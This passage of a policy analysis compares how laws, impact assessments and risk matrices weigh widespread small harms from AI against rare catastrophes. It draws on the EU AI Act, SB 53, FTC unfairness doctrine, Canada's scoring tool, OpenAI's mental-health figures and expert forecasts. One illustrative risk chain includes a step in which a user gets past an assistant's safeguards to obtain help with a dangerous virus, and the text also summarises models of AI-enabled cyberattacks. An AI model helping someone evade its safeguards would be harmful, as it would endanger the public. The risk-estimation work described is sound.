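This point applies to any threshold, but it matters more for Anthropic's draft than for California's SB 53. SB 53 uses the figures to decide which risks developers must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit the government's power to stop a model, and it bars other agencies and officials from suspending one. Officials might therefore be unable to block a model that threatened to kill 40 people.

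The word "imminent" may matter more than the figures. Harm B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, which few judges would call imminent. Under the draft, the government therefore probably could not block the invented assistant over either harm.

Other critics focused on who evaluates the models and how a court decides whether to block one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators would need no licence and that blocking a model would be very hard. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, so a small inconvenience to millions of users would count against blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

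Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added, in the statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. He didn't defend or change the threshold in the reported reply.

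### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a figure for deaths or damage. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model. The Act does use a number to decide which models to look at, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

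The definition applies to harm across a market or a society, so it doesn't rule out adding up small harms. Harm A is widespread enough, but it is hard to show that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, because weaker models also give wrong advice, and probably more of it.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models narrows the definition in practice. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists in its Frontier Governance Framework, including harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, considering areas such as public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. A slow financial loss could count under economic security, but only if the developer decides it is systemic. The Code treats rapid onset as one sign of a systemic risk, which favours sudden harms, but it also lists wide reach and compounding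 effects.

The AI Act's duty to report "serious incidents" has a much lower threshold. One death, serious harm to one person's health, or serious harm to property is enough. But the Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI *system*, meaning a finished product, while the duty falls on companies that provide the underlying *models*. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the duty is legally uncertain, and that this may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Even on a broad reading, a $150 loss is hardly serious harm to property, and the Act has no rule for adding up 10 million such losses.

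### Manipulation and very large platforms

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI, including systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The European Commission's original proposal in 2021 covered only physical and psychological harm. The final Act dropped that limit, and its introductory notes mention harm to financial interests.

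Those notes also mention harms that may accumulate over time. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban call for a case-by-case judgement that considers factors such as cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility. Repeated harms to one person can therefore probably be added together, but it is less certain that harms to many people can be. The ban covers harm to a "group of persons", but under the guidelines the effects on individuals should be material, so a trivial loss probably wouldn't become significant just because millions of people suffered it.

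For Harm A, it therefore matters whether the same people lose $150 every year, which the case doesn't specify. After ten years each of them would have lost $1,500, and a regulator could call that significant for someone on a low income. If a different 10 million people lost $150 each year, the total would be the same but the legal argument would be weaker. Either way, the ban would apply only if the assistant used manipulative or deceptive techniques, not if it made an honest mistake.

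The Digital Services Act is better suited to harms that are slight for each person. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take reasonable measures against them. The risks include negative effects on elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights. The Act would cover a recommendation system that shifted every voter's opinion very slightly, and the company wouldn't have to express the effect in deaths or dollars first.

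Harm A could be within scope too, because the fundamental rights in the Act include a high level of consumer protection. The company must consider both severity and probability, and the Act's introductory notes suggest considering whether an effect could reach a large number of people and how hard it would be to undo. These duties apply to an AI assistant only if it, or a part of it such as web search, counts as a covered service. The Act sets no scale for comparing a small effect on many users with a grave effect on a few, so the company has to decide for itself, subject to outside audits and the Commission's supervision.

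### Small harms under US consumer law

The clearest legal statement that small harms can add up predates all of these laws. In 1980 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out when it would treat a business practice as unfair, and Congress put the main test into law in 1994. The test requires that the injury to consumers be substantial, that they cannot reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under a footnote in the 1980 statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or if it raises a significant risk of concrete harm, so the same test can in principle cover rare disasters.

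In the 1980s, the pest-control company Orkin raised the yearly fee on about 207,000 contracts after promising customers that the fee for continued termite protection would stay fixed. The increases brought in more than $7 million over several years, or roughly $34 per contract. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the injury was substantial, even though each customer lost little.

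Harm A is about 200 times larger in total, and the loss per person is higher, but the other parts of the test would be harder to meet. The assistant's developer could argue that users can check its claims about bank charges, and that its advice saves most people money. The FTC would do better to challenge a narrower practice, such as leaving a known error uncorrected. Leaving the error in place would bring users little benefit to outweigh the harm, and people can't reasonably avoid an error they don't know about.

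The unfairness test thus counts a practice's harm to everyone it affects, while a single-incident rule counts each incident separately. But the FTC usually acts after people have lost money, and it has to find out about the losses first. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also stopped it from using the court procedure it had relied on most to obtain refunds. SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, but the unfairness test doesn't require one for finding widespread small losses. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without estimating the size of Harm A.

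## Scoring harms in impact assessments

Impact assessments don't usually have a severity threshold like those companies and legislators use, so an assessor can consider a harm as small as a $150 loss. Most methods rate harms by some combination of how badly they affect each person, how many people they affect, how hard they are to undo and how likely they are. Assessors can then add the ratings, average them, take the worst one or use their judgement to reach an overall level, and this choice can change which of two harms is rated worse.

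### Canada's points system

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment works by addition. The Government of Canada describes a calculation with four steps:

1. Officials answer 65 questions about risk. Riskier answers earn more points, and the total is the raw impact score, which can be at most 169.
2. They answer 41 questions about what they are doing to reduce the risk, such as consulting people and checking the data. The mitigation score can be at most 77.
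3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise it takes nothing off.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and therefore Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, it reaches the 80% mark, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, the department gets no credit and the system stays at Level III. One point can therefore change the kind of peer review and human involvement the system needs.

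The points come from six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The questions about impacts, such as those on rights and health, provide less than a third of the points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II ("moderate impact"). A system with no impact points and the maximum for everything else would score 69%, which is Level III ("high impact"). Neither system is likely to exist, since a system that can ruin lives usually handles sensitive data too, but these extremes show that the level reflects a project's overall risk rather than how much harm it might do.

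Under the instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is an odd rule for a risk assessment, because a department that has studied its system closely can score higher than one that hasn't. The rule is especially unhelpful for rare disasters, which people tend to know least about.

The government's list of topics for the impact questions doesn't include the number of people affected. That number appears in the guidance on reviews, which suggests that departments reassess a system more often if it affects many clients. Two systems that do the same thing to each client could therefore get the same score even if one has a thousand clients and the other has ten million.

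Suppose a department used the invented assistant to help decide benefit claims. Harm A would probably add only a few points for its effect on people's finances, because the department could repay the money. Harm B might add none, because officials answer questions about the decision they are automating, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the underlying model contributes to a disaster has little to do with benefit claims. The tool also has no separate rating for probability, so it can't show that Harm B is both very unlikely and very bad.

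### Rating each right separately in the EU

The EU AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. These organisations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Article 27, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires the assessment to describe how, how often and for how long the organisation will use the system, the categories of people it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what the organisation will do if the harm happens.

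The article sets no scale or formula for scoring harms. It requires categories of people rather than a count, so an organisation could name "loan applicants" without saying whether there are 500 of them or 5 million. It also gives no method for comparing a minor risk to one category with a grave risk to another, so the organisation has to use its own judgement.

The AI Act's duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment doesn't apply yet. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and organisations now have until December 2, 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). In November 2026, the European Commission announced a draft of the questionnaire that organisations will have to use, which follows the structure of Article 27 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).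 The public can comment on the draft until mid-January 2027.

A more detailed method already exists for researchers who apply for EU funding. Mantelero (2026) prepared it for the Commission's research department in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which states that it isn't official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the researcher rates each affected right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on all four factors above: likelihood, number of people, gravity and difficulty of repair. The method doesn't use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, offers a similar free tool that rates four indicators of risk for each right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

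Because the method rates each right separately, a low risk to education can't offset a very high risk to privacy. For the same reason, the method never directly compares Harm A with Harm B. Harm A would presumably be rated under consumer protection and Harm B under the right to life. If both were rated "medium", Harm A because it affects so many people and Harm B because it is so grave, the researcher would have no further rule for choosing between them.

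### The Council of Europe, ISO and NIST

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, has a voluntary method called HUDERIA. It comes closer than the others to naming the problem of small harms and rare catastrophes. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides severity into three parts:

- scale, which here means how serious the harm is, and not how many people suffer it
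- scope, which includes the number of people affected and how long the effects last
- reversibility, or how far it is possible to return people to their earlier situation

Assessors rate these, along with probability, for each harm and each affected group. The Council suggests that any way of combining the ratings may take into account both "low scope and high gravity" effects, which are close to Harm B, and "high scope and low gravity" effects, which are close to Harm A. For harms to democracy and the rule of law, it suggests considering wide and long-lasting effects on people, institutions and society.

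It doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Users choose whether to devise a calculation, a matrix, a set of rules or something more qualitative. This flexibility makes sense for a method meant to suit many countries and kinds of system, but two teams could follow the method correctly and rank Harm A and Harm B in opposite orders.

The Council's questions about scope are unusually useful for finding diffuse harm. Assessors consider whether effects build up over time, and whether a system could add to a wider harm in combination with similar systems. They also consider exposure, the proportion of a group that the system harms. In the invented case, Harm A affects only 2% of users, but if most of those 10 million people were pensioners with little experience of banking online, the exposure of that group could be very high.

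ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. It covers benefits and harms. Under the standard, organisations set their own impact scales and thresholds for sensitive uses. It doesn't provide a common formula, so a score of 3 at one company may not mean the same as a 3 at another.

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. Organisations are supposed to document the probability and magnitude of each impact. The framework has no separate scales for how many people are affected or how reversible the harm is, so an assessor has to treat both as part of magnitude. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, with one partial exception. It says development and deployment should stop safely where,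 for example, "catastrophic risks are present", until people can manage the risks well enough. An organisation that took this literally might stop work over Harm B without comparing it with Harm A.

| Method | What assessors rate | How they combine the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Mainly the project, its data and its effects, including reversibility | Add the points |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Specific risks to categories of people, with no set scale | Judgement |
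| EU advice for researchers | Likelihood, number of people, gravity and difficulty of repair | One level for each right, with no averaging across rights |
| HUDERIA | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability | The user chooses a method |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Benefits and harms, on the organisation's own scales | The organisation decides |
| NIST framework | Probability and magnitude | The organisation decides |

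### Adding, averaging and taking the worst score

None of these methods requires assessors to use the worst score as the overall score, but that rule is common elsewhere. US federal agencies, for example, rate the security of an information system on three aspects and use the highest rating for the whole system.

The next table compares the rules for three imaginary systems. An assessor has rated each system on three harms, from 1 (slight) to 5 (extreme).

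| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Unfair treatment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Danger to life | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Sum** | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| **Average** | 3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| **Worst score** | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The sum makes System X look worse than System Y, because three moderate harms outweigh one extreme danger to life. The sum also depends on how the designers divided the questions. If they split financial loss into "overcharging" and "bad advice", a system that did both would get twice as many points for much the same harm.

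The average puts the systems in the same order here, but it can fall when the assessor finds another harm. If the assessor discovers that System X also causes slight annoyance, with a score of 1, its sum rises from 9 to 10 but its average falls from 3 to 2.5, which makes the system look safer. Anyone could lower a system's average by listing many trivial harms.

Using the worst score as the overall rating keeps the danger to life in System Y visible, but it gives System Z the same rating even though Z is much worse than Y in two other ways. A developer could fix both of those problems without improving Z's rating. When a system poses both diffuse harms and a possible catastrophe, this rule tends to give the diffuse harms no influence on the rating.

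None of the rules recovers information that the ratings left out. If the score of 1 for financial loss means "$150 each", the sum, the average and the worst score will be the same whether ten people or 10 million people lost that amount.

### Risk matrices and the tied score

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity with a risk matrix, a grid with classes of likelihood along one side and classes of severity along the other. An assessor picks one class of each and reads the level of risk from the cell where the two meet, which is often coloured green, yellow or red. Some organisations number the classes and multiply the two numbers.

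On a five-by-five matrix, Harm A gets a 5 for likelihood, because it happens every year, and a 1 for severity, because $150 is a small loss for most people. Harm B gets a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for severity. Both score 5, but their expected harms differ greatly. At about $13 million per expected death, which is close to the values US agencies use, Harm B's 10 expected deaths a year come to $130 million. Harm A costs $1.5 billion a year, more than eleven times as much.

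Harm A ties with Harm B if its severity is rated by the loss to each person. An assessor who used the $1.5 billion total might rate its severity 4, which would give Harm A a score of 20 against 5 for Harm B. Organisations don't always make clear whether severity means the loss per person or the total. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts UK health service criteria for its own matrix. Those criteria put both death and "impacts on a large number of patients" in the top class of severity, so a minor harm to a great many patients could arguably go in the bottom class or the top one.

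*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of these matrices. One of Cox's objections is that very different risks can share a cell, which he calls range compression. For example, the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country, has put all likelihoods below 1 in 500 in its lowest class. Suppose Harm B killed a million people instead of 100,000, and its yearly chance were just under 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000. Its expected toll would rise about 200-fold, to nearly 2,000 deaths a year, but it would still score 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and still tie with Harm A. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

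Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox showed this with a matrix that classes frequency and severity as either "low" or "high". Both scales run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard that is low on both gets a low rating, and a hazard that is high on just one gets a medium rating. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, worse hazards are rarer. The table shows two such hazards.

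| | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Hazard 2 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Hazard 2 gets the higher rating although its risk is less than half as large. In this example, the matrix misorders every pair of a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard, whereas a coin toss would order about half of them correctly. This is why Cox says matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Harm A and Harm B fit this pattern, which Vatanpour and colleagues point out is common, partly because people work hard to make the worst hazards rare.

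When a risk score is likelihood multiplied by severity, the direction of the numbering can change which hazard ranks as worse. A review of 30 petroleum engineering papers, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that some organisations give the worst class the highest number and others give it the lowest. Suppose that, on five-point scales, one hazard is in the middle class for both likelihood and severity, and another has the greatest likelihood and the least severity. If 5 is worst, the first scores 3 × 3 = 9 and the second scores 5 × 1 = 5, so the first ranks as worse. If 1 is worst, the first still scores 9 and the second scores 1 × 5 = 5, but a lower score now means more risk, so the second ranks as worse.

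### How much do the faults matter in practice?

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian figures mostly from blood donors. The more severe infections were rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the infections in roughly the right order, with larger calculated risks in the higher category. It did compress the range, since calculated risks in the low category ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented hazards, based on a curve they fitted to the real data. The problem is real, but this one example suggests that it may be less common than one might expect from Cox's theory.

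Their "correct" ranking also relied on judgement. They gave infections severity values from 10 for the mildest to 100,000 for the worst, including HIV. Multiplying these values by frequency made the mild but very common TT virus 30 times as great a risk as HIV. Someone who found that absurd would want a wider severity scale, which would change the ranking. Multiplying numbers avoids some faults of a matrix, but assessors still have to decide how bad one harm is compared with another.

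People can misread a matrix even if its designers have put every risk in the right cell. In the National Risk Register, each likelihood class covers probabilities about five times as high as the one before, yet the 2017 edition numbered the classes 1 to 5. A reader could easily think that class 4 was twice as likely as class 2, when it is about 25 times as likely. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments about flood risks with 2,699 people in total. Matrices weren't always better than a short paragraph of text, but readers understood them better when the numbers showed the real steps, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

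Such numbers would help a reader judge Harm B's probability, but the two harms would still get the same score, because Harm A would score 625 × 1 and Harm B would score 1 × 625. To give them different scores, the designers would have to base both scales on real quantities, including the number of people. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a drinking water safety scheme in Alberta that does part of this. It first assigns numerical values to frequency and consequence, then uses their product to place each risk on the matrix. That probably avoids the worst reversals, provided the values are reasonable.

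Users also can't add up the results of a matrix, which is an important limitation for diffuse harm. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment, according to which no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium risk. If an organisation rates each of a thousand small harms as low, it can't use the matrix to tell when together they deserve more attention than one high risk.

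### What happens to the scores afterwards

Little evidence has been published about how officials use the scores from AI assessments. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a completed form for a system that helps staff manage their workload of benefit claims. The system had a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low for a deduction, so its final score was also 30. This put it at Level I, where the department needed no peer review or public notice. The score therefore affected what the department had to do, but one form isn't enough to tell whether officials would have acted differently without it.

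The World Privacy Forum (2024) studied the Canadian process in more depth and found that the government had changed the questions and scoring over time. As a result, scores from different years may not be comparable. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's version of the report, the researchers interviewed two senior members of the team that oversees the assessment and an immigration and refugee lawyer. The lawyer reads the published forms to find out how the immigration agency uses algorithms in decisions about his clients, so the written answers are presumably more useful to him than the total score.

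No study seems to have checked whether systems with high scores go on to do more harm than systems with low ones. Without such a study, nobody knows whether Level III systems are more dangerous than Level II systems, or whether the points for data, algorithms and impact have sensible weights.

### The case for rough scores

Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind a matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues don't want organisations to abandon matrices either. They argue that a matrix can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong, as long as it doesn't determine the decision. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends matrices while accepting many of the criticisms, thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also thinks a matrix helps people set priorities with some consistency and focus on the highest risks.

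Rough scores are easiest to defend for harms that have no good unit of measurement, such as a loss of dignity. An official who had to invent a unit might produce a figure that looked far more reliable than it was. An ordinal scale only requires officials to rank harms, not to say how far apart they are. Most people can agree that wrongly refusing someone a disability benefit is worse than sending the payment a day late, even if they couldn't say how many times worse. Adding or multiplying the ranks is a problem because it treats them as amounts.

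Even very uncertain numbers can be more useful than a score. Suppose assessors could only narrow the yearly chance of Harm B to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Its expected toll would be 1 to 100 deaths a year, or $13 million to $1.3 billion at the same value per death. Even the top of that range is below Harm A's expected harm of $1.5 billion. An assessor who reported the range and the number of people who lose $150 would tell a decision-maker much more than one who gave both harms a score of 5.

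## Estimating how often harms happen and how bad they are

Replacing a score with a range requires different kinds of evidence for Harm A and Harm B. Harm A happens to millions of people every year, so an analyst can count cases, but working out how many of them the assistant caused is hard. Harm B has never happened, so the analyst has to reason from the steps that would lead to it, from expert opinion or from other kinds of disaster.

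### Counting a diffuse harm

The basic calculation for a diffuse harm multiplies four numbers:

total harm = users × rate × share caused by the system × loss per person

For Harm A this is 500 million × 2% × 100% × $150, or $1.5 billion a year. We use 100% because the invented case assumes the assistant causes every loss. A real analyst would more likely start from a survey in which 2% of users had lost $150 after following the assistant's advice. If half of them would have made the same mistake anyway, the total falls to $750 million.

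OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental health problems in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
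|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. The weekly numbers also don't give a yearly total. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million.

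Small detection errors can greatly distort estimates when a condition is this rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others. It would flag 0.07% of users, more than three times the true share.

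Detectors also miss some people at risk. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its software sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. The company has also said that signs of risk can be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. It calls its 2025 figures an initial analysis and warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable, so a different percentage in future may reflect a change in method rather than a change in users.

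### Did the system cause it?

OpenAI's figures measure prevalence, or how common something is in a group. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Some of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's figures would have been planning suicide even if ChatGPT had never existed, and it may have helped some of them by directing them to a crisis line.

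To estimate how many cases of suicidal planning ChatGPT caused, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who don't use it. Suppose 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning, and 0.14% of the comparison group did. The difference is 0.01% of users, or 80,000 people. Attributing all 1.2 million cases to ChatGPT would overstate its effect by a factor of 15.

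Finding a fair comparison group is difficult. Lonely or distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which would make users look worse off even if the chatbot did no harm. Randomly assigning who gets a chatbot, or a new version of it, solves this problem. But reliably detecting a difference between 0.14% and 0.15% would take more than 2 million people in each group. OpenAI has enough users for a trial of that size, but most outside researchers don't. Even a good trial would measure only the net effect, so 80,000 extra cases could mean that the chatbot harmed 100,000 people and helped 20,000 others.

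The model's failure rate in tests doesn't show how many people it harms. OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and its automated grading found that 91% of the replies met the company's standards. Applying the other 9% to 1.2 million people would give 108,000 people harmed each week, but OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and a poor reply doesn't always hurt the person who reads it. What counts as a poor reply is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated replies on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

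### Harms that nobody reports

Many diffuse harms have no central records, so analysts rely on victims' reports. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). These totals leave out losses that victims didn't notice or didn't think worth reporting, so any estimate of all losses depends heavily on the share assumed to be reported. If reports covered half of all losses, the true 2025 total would be about $42 billion, and if they covered a tenth, it would be about $210 billion.

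A survey can find people who never reported a loss, but scaling its answers up to the whole population magnifies mistakes. If 1,000 people represent 250 million adults, each answer stands for 250,000 people. One respondent who wrongly claims to have lost $20,000 adds $5 billion to the national estimate.

The total also depends on what analysts include. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, compares 27 estimates and builds a composite one. The composite includes stolen money and the costs of response and defence, but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because they are harder to measure.

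Incident databases collect cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The public ones draw heavily on news reports, which makes them useful for learning what can go wrong but poor for learning how often it does. A journalist will write about a chatbot's part in a death, but not about a $150 mistake. The databases also don't record how often people used the same systems safely, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

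Insurers also lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses, according to EconoFact, which cites a report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal incident database modelled on aviation's, which lets pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. Such a database could collect many near misses that companies now keep to themselves, but it would help less with small losses that nobody notices.

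### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Analysts can estimate the chance of something that has never happened by breaking it into steps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that AI developers could adopt from the nuclear and aviation industries. An event tree starts with one event, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it.

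If Harm B were a biological attack, its yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 might come from a chain like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Someone tries to use the assistant to make a dangerous virus: 1 in 5
2. They get past the safeguards and receive help that they needed: 1 in 20
3. They succeed in making the virus: 1 in 20
4. They release it and it kills 100,000 people: 1 in 5

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1 in 10,000. Each one has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone who has got past the safeguards is probably more skilled than the average person who tries, so has a better chance of making the virus. An analyst who used the average person's chance at step 3 would underestimate the total. Missing other routes to the same disaster would also make the total too low.

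Errors multiply as well. If the true figure at every step were twice the estimate, the yearly chance would be 16 times as high, or 1 in 625. If every figure were half the estimate, it would be 1 in 160,000. The expected toll could therefore be from 0.6 to 160 deaths a year. At $13 million per expected death, this is about $8 million to $2.1 billion. The top of that range is above Harm A's $1.5 billion, so a seemingly modest error at each step can reverse the comparison.

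The nuclear industry's experience suggests that a risk model can be useful even if its totals are unreliable. SaferAI, a research group that wants AI companies to adopt such methods, describes this history in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic quantitative study of reactor risk. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with such faults.

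### Two models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI has applied the approach to criminals and states that use AI for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four things:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

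The researchers split the chance of success into steps, such as breaking into a network and moving between its computers. They then had to estimate how much AI changes each number. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one kind of attack, in which a gang of about ten people steals and locks a smaller company's data and demands a ransom. The experts estimated, for example, how likely the gang would be to complete a step if its AI model could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each answer, discussed their disagreements and then answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce the estimates in the role of five different experts.

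The researchers combined the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies these values together. AI of the kind available in late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. It lowered it in the other two, but Murray and colleagues think this was partly an artefact of how the AI model expressed its uncertainty.

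Murray and colleagues could check the AI model's answers against the human experts' only for the ransom attack. The two sets of probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the AI model's answers for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk could be more than ten times the AI model's. The human experts' average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results because a few very high values pulled it up. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

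A critic who commented on SaferAI's account doubted that the multiplication was worth doing, because the model treats its factors as independent and keeps defences fixed. If an attack became very profitable, more criminals would try it and companies would spend more on defence. The critic would rather ask experts directly about the total damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a model shows where the risk comes from. It accepted that combining the answers might cancel out the benefit of asking narrower questions, and that it has not yet tested the models against real incidents. It is probably best to build the model and also ask experts for a direct estimate of the total.

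Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated both the likelihood and the damage in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself, and they studied worms that destroy or lock data. Their model is simpler than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, from lone hackers to states, it multiplies the chance that the class could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one member would want to. It then combines these results across classes and multiplies by the damage, which they put at $10 billion to $150 billion.

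In 2025, 21 cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters answered a survey, and 17 answered a second round. They imagined that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of attack code within three months, and that anyone could download the AI model without safeguards. According to the risk model, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When the respondents estimated the risk directly, their answers implied that it would rise about three to five times.

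Harm A's $1.5 billion a year falls within the model's range, so even a serious estimate might not show which of two such harms is larger. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos model can do.

### Asking experts for the total

For some catastrophes, expert opinion is almost the only evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Such an epidemic would be about the size of Harm B. The experts predicted that the risk would rise substantially if AI models passed certain ability tests.

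In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts about larger disasters. One was a catastrophe related to AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, so much of the uncertainty is about AI progress. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%.

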